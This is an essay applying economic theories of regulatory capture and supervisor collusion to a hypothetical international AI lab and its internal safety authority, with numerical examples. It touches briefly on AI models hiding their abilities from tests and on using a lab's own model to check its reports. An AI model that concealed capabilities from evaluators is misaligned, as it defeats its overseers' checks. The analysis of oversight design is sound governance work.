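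The testing formula gives a rough idea of when pressures from different governments would cancel out. Suppose each member that wants speed adds 0.2 units to the cost of every week of testing, and each member that wants delay subtracts 0.2.

| Members wanting speed | Members wanting delay | Total support | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12√t − 1.6t | 14.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 12√t − 2t | 9 |
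| 6 | 4 | 12√t − 2.4t | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 12√t − 3.2t | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 12√t − 4t | 2.25 |

When the member governments are evenly split, the authority asks for nine weeks, the same as it would if no government interfered. When all ten want speed, their combined pressure has the same effect as doubling management's influence. The strengths of these pressures are invented, and only the record of existing international organisations can show how much pressure governments apply in practice.

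Members may not have equal influence either. If the same total pressure were split in proportion to the founders' equity shares in the Forethought plan (52 per cent for the US, 15 per cent for the other eight together), and the US wanted speed while the others all wanted delay, the eight would offset less than a third of the US pressure. The authority would then ask for about 3.7 weeks.

Governments with opposing interests may also trade concessions instead of offsetting each other's influence. One might want a short review of a model its hospitals are waiting for, while another wants a short review of a model for its banks. Each could drop its objection to the other's request, and the authority would then face pressure to review both models quickly.

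Members are most likely to disagree about how to divide the gains. Under the Forethought plan, they could argue over, for example, which company gets the contract and what values the models should have. They have less reason to disagree about starting a training run, because they share profits in proportion to their investment, and an earlier model could bring everyone earlier profits. Fear of a rival outside the lab would unite them further. MacAskill hopes that a monopoly on AGI development would reduce that fear and let the project slow down or pause for months at a time. A member might also prefer delay if it expected most of the benefits to go to the US but thought an accident would hurt everyone.

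The council could stop governments from pressing the authority separately by setting the authority's budget and appointing its head in a single collective vote. Bernheim and Whinston similarly treat shareholders as one principal because shareholders decide managers' pay together, even when they disagree. But if most council members wanted speed, the council would give the authority one clear instruction to hurry.

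## Collusion between a supervisor and those it supervises

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker wrote about governments and industries, and said little about the relationship between an inspector and the people the inspector sees every week. Jean Tirole, a French economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying that relationship in the mid-1980s. He wrote about foremen, auditors and army colonels, among others. The example lab's safety authority works inside the organisation it reviews, so Tirole's theory fits it more closely than the earlier ones do.

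### Counting faulty parts

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes organisations with three tiers. The *principal* at the top wants work done well but cannot watch it. The *agent* at the bottom does the work. The *supervisor* between them does none of the work, but learns things about the agent that the principal cannot see and reports them to the principal. A restaurant owner, a maître d'hôtel and a waiter form one such hierarchy. In the example lab, the council is the principal, the safety authority is the supervisor and management is the agent.

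Tirole's main illustration is a factory where a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample of them for faults. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, and so must base the worker's pay on the engineer's count of faults. The engineer can leave faults out of the report but cannot invent any, because the worker would ask to see the bad part.

If the engineer and the worker cannot secretly exchange money or favors, the owner can get the truth by paying the engineer a flat wage. The engineer earns the same whatever the report contains, so has no reason to lie. (A tiny bonus for each fault would give an indifferent engineer a reason to report truthfully.) The owner then knows as much as if they had checked the sample themselves, at the cost of one ordinary salary.

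Now suppose the engineer and the worker can trade favours, and the owner docks the worker $10 for each fault. If the engineer finds five, the worker would lose $50, so the worker can offer the engineer $20 for a clean report and both are better off. Once they do this routinely, the worker has no reason to take care. The owner could pay the engineer a bonus for each fault reported. But if the bonus is below $10, the pair still do better by hiding faults and splitting the money, and if it is above $10, they do better by making bad parts on purpose and reporting every one. Tirole concluded that a supervisor in this position is "completely useless", and that the owner would do better not to hire one.

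Tirole presented this as an extreme case. If customers later complain about bad parts, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the complaints, giving the engineer a reason to press the worker. Collusion also does no harm if the results are monetary and the supervisor is willing to bear all the risk, as the owner of a business does. Neither solution is much use in the lab, because a dangerous model may look fine for years and no reviewer could bear the losses from a catastrophe.

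### Favours, peace and later jobs

Tirole used money in the model for simplicity but expected most real payments to take other forms, because a principal who discovers a cash payment can use it as proof. A *hidden transfer* is a favour that the principal cannot see, or can see but cannot prove was a reward. For example, when a defence contractor hires the official who used to oversee its contracts, the hire may be public, but the contractor can say that the official was the best candidate, and this may be true.

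Tirole relied mostly on other people's studies of organisations for evidence. The French sociologist Michel Crozier had studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly, and found that foremen usually sided with their workers when dealing with superiors. In return, foremen got a calmer workshop, and workers blamed people higher up when something went wrong. The economist Frederic Scherer had found that American weapons contractors hired officials they had dealt with, took the blame for officials' failures, and held back from criticising decisions they thought wrong.

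This evidence does not fully support the theory. It shows that supervisors slant their reports and exchange favours with the people they supervise, but not that the favours cause the slanting. Tirole also counted affection and respect as possible transfers. If a foreman's liking for the workers counts as a transfer, it is hard to imagine a case of leniency that the theory couldn't explain.

The director of the example lab could offer rewards other than money: computing time for a reviewer's own research, praise to the council for the authority's constructive approach, or a job in the research divisions. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company might prefer jobs to bribes. Each hiring is public, so it shows the next regulator that the company rewards leniency. They find that allowing such jobs only after certain reports is usually more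 efficient than banning them. The lab could, for instance, let reviewers move to the research side if they had reported a serious problem there. The model can't show how much job prospects sway real supervisors, which would take field studies.

Courts won't enforce a hidden bargain, so a reviewer who buries a finding has to trust the director to return the favor later. Tirole argued that people keep such promises mainly because they expect to go on dealing with each other, so long working relationships make collusion easier. Economists had mostly recommended long relationships because partners who know each other well have better information and less chance to exploit each other.

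The supervisor may also have a long relationship with the principal, but Tirole gave two reasons why its relationship with the agent usually matters more. The agent knows how well the work went, so it can tell at once whether the supervisor covered for it, whereas the principal would need years of reports to judge the supervisor's loyalty. People near the top also tend to change jobs more often. Both reasons seem to apply to the lab. The director would know which tests had gone badly, while council delegates would read a summary a few times a year and probably return to their ministries soon.

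A supervisor may also cover for an agent without getting a favour in return, as Tirole noted briefly at the end of the paper. A colonel who reports a failure in the regiment admits to having supervised it badly. Similarly, if the authority's reviewers let a training run start in January and in June found a danger they could have caught earlier, reporting it would mean having to explain why they had let the run start. The lab could reduce this problem by using different reviewers at each checkpoint.

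### Strangers and fixed rules

Most of Tirole's remedies weaken the relationship between supervisor and agent. An organisation can rotate supervisors before they form close ties with the agents. Members of France's *Grands Corps*, its elite bodies of civil servants, depend less on any one institution because their pay is secure and they move often. Consulting firms are similarly independent, but they are expensive and often see less of what goes on.

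Rotation would be difficult in the lab, because a reviewer might need months to learn its test systems and few people could do the work. Field evidence is again needed to tell whether long postings make supervisors more lenient. Outsiders would have to be watched too, and Tirole pointed out that countries with a special police unit to check the police have not solved police misconduct.

Another remedy is to take away the supervisor's discretion. Tirole's example is a foreman who knows that a worker has a good reason to be absent but has no authority to allow it. Tirole thought this helped explain why large organisations become bureaucracies. If those at the top cannot trust the people in the middle to use judgement, they impose rules instead. A rule that every large training run must have three weeks of tests, with no waivers, would leave the lab's reviewers with far fewer favours to trade.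 It would also rule out sensible waivers, and somebody would have to write it before knowing what the next model could do.

Tirole also discussed rewards of fixed total size. A teacher who must grade pupils against the class average can't give them all high grades, so the class as a whole has nothing to gain by winning the teacher over. The lab's equivalent would be to have research teams compete for a fixed number of approvals each year. That would make for a bad safety review, because the authority would have to approve the least dangerous proposals even if all of them were too dangerous.

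Rules can also protect the agent. Tirole remarked that the principal and the supervisor may collude against the agent, especially where the agent is there only briefly. For example, conscripts leave the army after a short time while their officers stay, and a convict has less contact with the police and the courts than they have with each other. *La collusion dans les firmes* (Vafaï, 2015) added this kind of collusion to the standard model, so a firm must decide separately whether to deter each kind.

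In the lab, a majority of the council might want to stop a project for commercial reasons and promise the head of the authority a second term for finding a safety reason to stop it. Published criteria for refusing a run would give management some protection from its supervisor in such a case, and would also make an improper approval easier to spot.

### The price of an honest report

The factory engineer was useless partly because favours reached the engineer at full value. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991), Laffont and Tirole assumed instead that favours lose value before they reach the supervisor. They applied the three tiers to Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly firm.

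The firm has either low or high costs, and Congress cannot tell which. Congress has to pay a low-cost firm more than it needs to stay in business, or the firm will pose as a high-cost one. Economists call this excess a *rent*. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. If it reports proof that they are low, the firm loses its rent, so a low-cost firm wants the agency to say it found nothing.

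Suppose a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, because an official would rather have cash than a dinner, and because both sides risk a scandal. If silence is worth an amount Φ to the firm, the most it can offer in favours is Φ/(1 + λ), as the agency values them. Congress can make honesty pay by offering a reward s for reporting the proof, where

s ≥ Φ/(1 + λ)

Suppose hiding a dangerous test result is worth 100 to the lab's management, and favours are worth 40 per cent as much to the authority as they cost management. Then 1 + λ is 2.5, and management can offer favours worth at most 40 to the authority, so the council has to pay it at least 40 for reporting the result. The council pays only when there is a danger to report, so if one review in four finds one, the expected cost is 10 per review. Nobody would create a danger to collect this reward, since a reported danger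 costs management 100 and earns the authority only 40.

Congress can also reduce what the firm gains from silence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, it does this by giving a high-cost firm a contract closer to simple reimbursement, so a low-cost firm gains less by pretending to have high costs. But a high-cost firm then has less reason to save money.

The lab's council could also stop linking the director's reappointment to release dates, or schedule other work for the computers during a halt. If other projects can use two-thirds of the computer time, a three-week halt costs $70 million instead of $210 million. Reducing the stake lowers the necessary reward in proportion.

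| Situation | Value of silence to management | Share of a favour's cost that reaches the authority | Smallest reward that works | Expected cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| Harsher penalties when the authority reports a danger | 200 | 40% | 80 | 20 |
| Council halves the stake | 50 | 40% | 20 | 5 |
| Favours become easier to pass | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |

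Harsher penalties raise the reward needed to keep a supervisor honest, because management will offer more to avoid them. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, proved a version of this for company auditors, in which raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer. If the council punishes the director whenever a test goes badly, silence therefore becomes more valuable to the director. Punishing only concealment would instead reduce that value, provided somebody has a fair chance of discovering it.

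The formula looks less practical with dollar amounts in it. If management valued silence at the full $210 million, the reward would have to be $84 million, which no council would pay its reviewers for a single finding. The director's personal stake is smaller, because the director doesn't keep the savings and can offer only favours that the director controls. Even so, reducing that stake looks more promising than rewarding reviewers enough to offset it.

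In the previous section's table of ten governments, those that wanted speed and those that wanted delay partly cancelled each other out. Laffont and Tirole show why opposing pressures may not cancel out when the supervisor's power lies in withholding information. In one version of their model, a low-cost firm wants to hide its costs to keep its rent, while the plant's neighbours want to hide proof of high costs, because without that proof Congress will ask a high-cost firm to produce less and so pollute less. Congress then has to reward the agency for reporting either kind of proof, so both pressures increase what it spends. Consumers who want more output have no power in the model, because they gain when the truth comes out and so have nothing to pay the agency to hide.

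In the lab, management might pay the safety authority to hide evidence of danger, and a government that wanted delay might pay it to hide evidence of safety. Hiding evidence of safety is harder, because management would usually have that evidence too and could take it straight to the council.

### Auditors from inside and outside

The council could send someone to check the authority's work instead of raising the reward. Kofman and Lawarree compared internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They found that the best contract may involve sending external auditors at random.

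Suppose outsiders recheck one review in five and would find anything hidden. Management's expected gain from silence falls from 100 to 80, so it can offer favours worth at most 32. If a reviewer caught hiding something would lose a career worth 100, the reviewer also faces an expected loss of 20. The council then needs to offer a reward of only 12, at an expected cost of 3 per review. The random checks are worth having if each costs less than 35.

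That calculation assumes that the outsiders are honest and can understand the evidence. In a separate article, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) dropped the assumption of honesty and showed that two corruptible supervisors can control each other. The arrangement resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. If one reviewer reports a danger and the other stays silent, the council can reward the first and punish the second, so neither can rely on the other's silence. The authority's 40 staff should make it harder to corrupt than a lone inspector, but not if its head alone decides what the council sees.

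A council might also stop checking. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing, and found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when penalties for fraud are very stiff. If outside checks at the lab found nothing for five years, cutting them would look like a good way to save money. The council could guard against this by paying for several years of checks in advance.

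Preventing all collusion may cost more than it saves. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, considered a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and who therefore has to reward both for refusing bribes. Suppose nine in ten of the lab's reviewers would report a danger for their ordinary salary. Rewarding everyone costs the council an average of 10 per review. Without rewards, one danger in ten goes unreported, and since a quarter of reviews turn up a danger, one review in 40 leaves a danger unreported. The reward is then worth paying only if an unreported danger does more than 400 of harm, which is four times what silence is worth to management. It might be sensible to accept some collusion over padded expenses, but the harms that the authority exists to prevent are likely to be far greater than 400.

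All these calculations assume that the reviewer has already investigated. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also considered supervisors who accept a favour in return for not monitoring at all. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

Safety testing at the frontier may be neither. Let p be the chance of finding a danger and c the cost to the reviewer of a proper search. Management would offer favours worth up to 40p to prevent the search, so the reward R has to satisfy

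pR − c ≥ 40p, or R ≥ 40 + c/p

If c is 2 and p is one in four, the reward rises from 40 to 48. If only one review in a hundred would find a danger, the reward rises to 240. That is more than management loses from a reported danger, so the two sides could profit by creating one, as the engineer and worker did with their deliberately bad parts. For rare dangers, the council would do better to specify the tests, confirm that the reviewers ran them, and pay for the work regardless of what it found.

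### Threats

A captor can also use punishment. In *Capture by Threat*, Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella (2003) modelled politicians who want to be re-elected and whom interest groups can harass for choosing good policies. In their model, the wish for re-election would otherwise be enough to produce good policies, but harassment can lead even a politician who takes no bribes to choose bad ones.

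Threats can be much easier for a director to use than favours, because the director has to deliver a favour every time a reviewer cooperates but never has to carry out a successful threat. A threat may also leave less evidence than a job offer. In the example lab, the director might let reviewers know that difficult colleagues tend not to have their contracts renewed, or that the council will hear who caused the latest delay. If such threats would leave a reviewer 30 worse off for reporting a danger, and silence would still bring favours worth 40, the council's reward for reporting has to be at least 70. Removing management's control over contract renewals would be simpler than offering such a reward.

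A director's threat to punish reviewers who report a danger has to be believable. Punishing a reviewer after the report won't undo it and may cause a scandal, so a director with only one reviewer might not bother. With 40 reviewers, punishing one would warn the other 39. Laffont and Tirole make a similar point about supervisors who use threats to extort payment. In their model the threat is empty because the supervisor ends up earning more by telling the truth, but they allow that a supervisor with many subordinates might build a reputation for carrying out threats. The lab's authority would review many research teams, so it could in principle extort favours from them.

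### A council that may not want to know

The greatest difficulty in applying these models to the lab is that they assume the principal at the top wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole called their benevolent Congress "clearly an oversimplification", since interest groups influence legislators too. The ten governments on the lab's council would share the profits from going ahead. If they had promised their voters a new medical model by spring, they might prefer not to hear about a bad test result in February. They would then have little reason to reward the authority for findings, and a flat salary would no longer guarantee honesty if the people who renewed it disliked the news.

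Laffont and Tirole suggest treating an agency and its friendly oversight committee as one supervisor, with the rest of the legislature as the principal. In the lab, the authority and the governments with the most to gain would be the supervisor, and the remaining governments would be the principal. This works only if the remaining governments want the evidence and can get it without going through those with the most to gain.

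If all ten preferred silence, the principal would have to be the public, which has no reward to offer and no access to the test results. Tirole described something similar in state-owned companies. Citizens are the real owners but know little about how the companies operate, so a government can tolerate waste in return for employees' votes and no strikes. In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1989) argued that limits on decision-makers' powers affect how likely they are to side with an interest group. For the lab, that is a reason to put some limits in the founding treaty, where a council majority in a hurry could not easily remove them.

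The collusion models also assume firm evidence, which the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model can hide but not invent. A reviewer in the lab may have to judge whether an AI model's odd behaviour in a test is harmless or a sign of something worse, and a reward for findings would encourage the more serious interpretation. The council could pay the reward only when outside experts agreed with the finding, but it would have to wait for their judgment and trust it.

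Tirole also assumes that the supervisor cares only about income, which probably makes the lab look worse than it would be. People who join a safety authority are likely to care about safety, and an accident could hurt them as well. A reviewer who would pay 50 to avoid feeling responsible for a disaster needs no reward to turn down favours worth 40.

That protection depends on the reviewer recognising the danger. In all these models, a colluding supervisor either knows what it is hiding or has chosen not to look. But a reviewer who has worked alongside the researchers for three years may look carefully at a worrying result and sincerely conclude, as they do, that it is normal.

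## Cognitive capture: shared outlook, status and borrowed information

A reviewer who sincerely shares the researchers' view isn't acting out of fear or hope of favours, so paying for honest reports won't help. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tries to explain how supervisors come to share an industry's view. He studies the American bank regulators who gave banks much of what they wanted for most of the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. He calls the process cultural capture because it works through unstated shared understandings. The economist Willem Buiter wrote that officials absorb an industry's outlook "as if by osmosis".

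One of Kwak's cases began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. During the lawsuit, Citibank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that the fees were subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business because the state regulated lightly. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

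This looks like capture, but Kwak doubts that anyone could prove it. The regulator could plausibly argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper for everybody. The later crisis doesn't prove that deregulation was a mistake given what people knew at the time, since a sensible gamble can turn out badly. Kwak is highly sceptical, though, that the crisis was a fluke. He therefore asks why officials with two plausible arguments so often preferred the banks' argument.

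### Belonging, admiration and acquaintance

Part of Kwak's answer is that people trust members of their own group more, even when the group means nothing. In one experiment, volunteers sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to their own group and punished its members less. Swiss officers in training who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers. People also like to act the way they think people like them should. A regulator who sees the job as looking after efficient markets will find the argument about cheaper credit more appealing than one who sees it as protecting customers.

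Before 2010 no federal agency had the protection of bank customers as its main job, so few people became bank regulators to do that. Many regulators also moved into the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak sets aside the effect of their new salaries and argues that regulators and lobbyists were the same people at different points in their careers. He also tells a story, though it is only an anecdote, in which staff from the new consumer bureau visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person worked for the bank's regulator but replied, "No, I'm one of you."

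Reviewers in the example lab might find it even harder to see the researchers as another group. Many would have trained with them, and some would have written papers with researchers whose training runs they now review. But Kwak thinks the US Environmental Protection Agency resists industry partly because it attracts people with strong views about protecting the environment. A safety authority might similarly attract people who worry about AI, and how they see themselves would then make them stricter.

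Status can also sway people when it has nothing to do with the question. Experimenters gave volunteers a trivia quiz and labelled some of them "stars", effectively at random. When the volunteers later bargained over money, the stars got better offers. Kwak also cites a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs.

Bankers had high status. They earned far more than their regulators, and at one point financial firms hired 40 per cent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Bankers also had the support of famous economists. When banks wanted to use statistical models to calculate how much capital to hold against losses, regulators who might not follow the mathematics had to choose between two theories. The old one, which everyone knew was wrong, treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as any commercial loan. The new one had little practical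 testing, but Nobel prizewinners supported it. Kwak concedes that academics' approval may be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct.

A reviewer in the lab could face the same choice. The head of a research division may have invented the training method under review, and probably knows more than the reviewer about making it work. Deferring to them would feel like respecting expertise. But being good at training models may not make someone any better at judging whether a model is safe.

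Personal relationships are Kwak's third route. People are more likely to go along with others who are watching them and whom they expect to meet again. One study found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the cashiers just behind, who could see the cashier working, unless they rarely shared a shift. In 2009 the blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a meeting at the US Treasury. Kwak says such meetings offered no material benefit except cookies, but Waldman wrote afterwards that he had come away more sympathetic to the officials, and so "corrupted, a little".

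Banks could keep up this sort of contact for longer than their critics. Consumer groups campaigned hard while Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010. By early 2011 the agencies were writing the detailed rules, and the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission estimated that more than 90 per cent of the commission's last 475 meetings had been with large institutions or corporations. As Kwak admits, the effect of such contact is hard to separate from that of the revolving door, because an official who favours acquaintances may also be hoping for a job. In the lab, reviewers would see the researchers every day and might never meet an outsider whom a run had put at risk.

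Kwak doesn't claim to have shown that identity, status or friendship decided any particular rule. People have many reasons for their beliefs, and nobody can isolate one of them inside a working agency as they could in a laboratory. Free-market economics, well-funded think tanks and the election of presidents who wanted less regulation could account for much of the record. Identity, status and friendship are also part of all social life, so they can't by themselves explain why regulators became more accommodating when they did. Kwak suggests that growing complexity, lobbying and bankers' pay strengthened their influence. The experiments he cites show that such influences exist, but bargaining games between volunteers can't show how much they would sway a trained examiner who has extensive material to review.

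He expects cultural capture to matter most where supervisors resemble the people they supervise and know them socially, where the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and where the issues are technical. The example lab would meet all of these conditions. Its social purpose might be especially persuasive, because reviewers and researchers could both believe they were there to make AI safe.

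If Kwak is right, a reviewer who has adopted a view partly because admired people hold it would be harder to win back than one who takes favours, since the first may not know where the view came from. A supervisor who sides with an industry for gain would accept a better offer from somebody else. The two kinds of capture can also reinforce each other, because a reviewer who hopes for a research job will be more comfortable being lenient if leniency also seems right.

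### More than anyone can read

Supervisors can also lose control of a decision while keeping an independent outlook. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when American agencies write rules. The law makes an agency consider everything people send it about a proposed rule, but doesn't limit how much they can send. (Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of written arguments.) Companies therefore have good reason to raise every technical point they can, and they can back up each one with a threat to sue. Groups that represent the public run out of money or experts and drop out, which leaves the agency with a huge amount of material from one side.

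Wagner calls this information capture. It can defeat officials determined to resist industry. It doesn't require a plot, because each company may be leaving nothing out simply to protect its own position. Wagner draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that organisations run short of attention rather than information.

Most rules get little outside attention. The Environmental Protection Agency issued about 334 a year in the late 1980s. Wagner and two colleagues checked ninety of its standards for toxic air pollution and found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15 per cent. Companies could take advantage of this obscurity, but it doesn't show that they did. The legal scholar Steven Croley thought the evidence for information capture was limited at best, because rival groups can challenge a one-sided submission. Wagner answers that the rivals have often given up by then.

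Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in American AI policy by counting the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory. This finding counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's broader claim, because comparing comments of equal length removes the volume that worries her. The study also left out appended reports, meetings and telephone calls.

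In the example lab, the researchers would write the risk reports that the authority reads. Suppose the report on one training run is 3,000 pages long with its appendices, and a careful reviewer can read 50 pages a day. One person would need 60 working days. Ten people could finish in six, but each would have read only 300 pages, and they might miss a danger that becomes clear only when someone compares page 200 with page 2,700. A report could get this long without deliberate padding, because engineers who fear blame for an omission will include every log.

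The lab would also lack the rivals Croley relies on, since no competitor or campaign group would see the file. A page limit would save time, but the researchers would then choose what to leave out. The authority could ask an AI model to summarise the full report, but if it used the lab's own model, it would be relying on the kind of system it was supposed to check.

### What only the lab knows

Even a short report is of limited use to reviewers who can't check it. McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, examines this problem after the financial crisis, when Congress tried to make financial regulators more capable but left the basic structure of finance alone. In McCarty's model, as The New Rambler summarises it, companies in a complex field can in effect dictate how they are regulated, because they know things about the effects of regulation that the regulator doesn't. McCarty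 calls the resulting gains "expertise rents". A legislature may even do better with an agency that sympathises with the industry.

McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), suggests why. In its model, the agency can learn about the field only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the field, the more closely the outcome matches what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less into regulating itself, because it fears the agency will exploit what the firm has built.

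Suppose the lab's researchers could spend six months building a test that shows whether a model is hiding its abilities. Management might decide not to build it if a strict authority would use it to stop the lab's training runs. A friendlier authority would be more likely to get the test but would make less use of it.

An authority that couldn't judge the evidence at all could only accept management's word or refuse everything. Suppose management proposes 100 runs. Ninety are safe and worth 10 each to the public. The other ten are worth −60 each because they carry a hazard that management would accept but the public would not. Approving all of them yields 900 − 600 = 300 and refusing all of them yields 0, so the authority defers to management. If it could identify the ten hazardous runs, it could refuse only those and the public would gain 900.

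If each hazardous run instead cost the public 100, approving every run would leave the public 100 worse off, and the authority should refuse them all. Management would then have a reason to make concessions, but withdrawing two of the ten hazardous runs would be enough to make approving the rest worthwhile. Management would concede even that much only if it believed the authority would refuse everything, and ten governments that had paid for the lab would probably not tolerate a blanket refusal for long.

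Philip Wallach, who reviewed McCarty's chapter for The New Rambler, doubts its assumptions that enough spending will reveal a rule's true effects and that firms fully understand the harm they do to society. Both assumptions seem especially doubtful at a frontier AI lab, where even the researchers may not know what a new model can do. If the safety authority deferred to them, it might adopt their optimism without becoming better informed.

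Some of the authority's disadvantage would come from depending on the lab's systems rather than from a lack of knowledge. The council could reduce that dependence by guaranteeing the authority computing time and access to the models. The council would have more trouble finding people who understand frontier training but didn't learn it alongside the lab's researchers.

### Whether capture needs a captor

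All of these mechanisms can operate without anyone intending to capture the authority. Carpenter and Moss accept that officials may not realise how far an industry has influenced them, but they still count it as capture only if somebody deliberately steered the supervisor.

There is good reason to be strict about what counts as cognitive capture, because a reviewer who changes their mind may be right to do so. Suppose a reviewer arrives at the lab believing that a certain test result is alarming, and over three years sees it in forty models that turn out to be harmless. A good scientist would stop being alarmed. If critics call every such change capture, no reviewer could learn anything from the researchers without arousing suspicion. Wallach complains that the charge also lets critics dismiss anyone who defends an agency as an unwitting tool of special interests.

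The main reply is that a dangerous model does the same damage whether or not anyone meant to mislead the reviewers who approved it. Kwak argues that if governments guard only against self-interest, they protect regulators from bribery but not from other kinds of influence. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) explains how industry can capture an agency even when its officials want to protect the public, because industry dominates the information that reaches them. Shapiro would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, and would require the agency or the industry to show that the agency had done its best for the public. He argues that steady agreement between an agency and an industry is suspicious because most American regulatory statutes require as much protection as is reasonable, while industry usually wants as little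 as it can get.

Shapiro's presumption does not require proof of intent, but it would produce many false alarms in the example lab. Management might drop its most dangerous proposals before the authority saw them, and an honest authority could then agree with management most of the time.

Intent matters when the council chooses a remedy. If the director had arranged for the friendliest researchers to work with the most sceptical reviewers, the council could discipline the director. If the friendships had formed on their own, there would be nobody to punish, and the council would have to change who did the reviewing or what they read. In an intermediate case, a director might seat reviewers among the research teams for good reasons, notice that they had become more lenient, and leave them there. Even if the council knew the director's motives, it still wouldn't know how many dangers the authority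 was missing.

### The same evidence from a different messenger

In principle, persuasion and capture differ in what would change the reviewer's mind. Reviewers persuaded by evidence should reach the same conclusion when a stranger presents it and change their minds if it changes. Kwak thinks experiments on real regulatory policy are unlikely to be practical, but a lab that reviews its own work many times a year could try some.

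For example, all 40 reviewers could assess the same risk report, with a famous researcher's name on half the copies and no name on the rest. Suppose 16 of the 20 who see the name approve the run, compared with nine of the 20 who don't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about one time in 20, so the name probably made a difference. The reviewers might still be judging well, since a researcher whose past reports were accurate deserves more trust. The experiment also wouldn't detect a mistaken assumption that all 40 shared. The IMF's evaluators blamed this kind of groupthink for some of its failures before the 2008 crisis.

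A better test would use cases where somebody knows the right answer. A few people could plant faults in some models and mix them with sound ones, without telling the reviewers which were which. The lab could then vary one influence at a time.

| Influence | What the lab would vary | Result that would suggest a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with a group | Whether the report seems to come from someone with the reviewer's own training | Reviewers miss more faults when it does |
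| Status | Whether a famous researcher has vouched for the model | Reviewers miss more faults when one has |
| Relationships | Whether new reviewers sit with a research team for a year, decided by lot | Those who sat with a team miss more faults |
| Too much information | Whether the report has 100 pages or 3,000 | Reviewers find the fault in the short report but not in the long one |
| Borrowed expertise | Whether reviewers get the researchers' analysis or only the raw results | Reviewers repeat a mistake that someone planted in the analysis |

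The lab would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who condemned every model would find every fault. Suppose the two groups of new reviewers raise the same number of false alarms, but those who sat with a research team find six in ten faults and the others find nine in ten. Contact with the researchers has then damaged the first group's judgement. If the results are reversed, the researchers have taught that group something useful.

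Neither result would show whether management had intended it. To satisfy Carpenter and Moss, the council would need further evidence, such as a memo in which the director proposed the seating plan to make the reviewers more lenient. The experiments are also limited because people can plant only the faults they have thought of. Reviewers could find all of those and still, like the researchers, miss a danger that nobody at the lab had imagined.

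## The case that capture is diagnosed too often

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss noticed that these charges suited the events, but that hardly anyone had backed them with solid evidence. They thought much academic work had the same weakness, and proposed one standard of proof for every kind of capture, whether it works through favours, threats or a shared outlook. Someone who alleges capture should

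1. say what the public interest required, in a form that others could argue against and show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
3. show that the special interest intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose the example lab's safety authority cuts its tests from nine weeks to six. A critic might argue that a week of testing serves the public if it prevents more than $70 million of expected harm, the weekly cost of the idle machines. The director can dispute that figure, so the argument passes the first part of the test for capture. If past results suggest that each of the three weeks cut had prevented about $100 million of harm, the cut was a move away from the public interest. The critic still has to show that management caused it. Minutes from a month before the cut that record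 the director asking council members to threaten the authority's budget would probably be enough. Without such evidence, the critic has shown only that the authority made a bad decision that suited management.

Most accusers leave out the third part, evidence that the industry lobbied against the public interest, because it is hard to document. They offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss respond by quoting a character in a P. D. James novel who says every death would be suspicious "if one looked only at motive". They apply the same standard to Richard Olney's 1892 letter, which capture theorists have quoted ever since. It shows what one railroad lawyer expected of the Interstate Commerce Commission, but not what the commission later did.

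### Every policy has winners

Stigler's rule was to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, saw a "lurking danger of tautology" in this. Any regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is almost certain to find some. If the lab's authority demands more secure data centres, the member state that already has them will gain. If it relaxes the demand, management will gain. If it does nothing, those who benefit from the existing rule will continue to benefit. A researcher who would interpret every one of these outcomes as capture can't use the one that happened as evidence of it.

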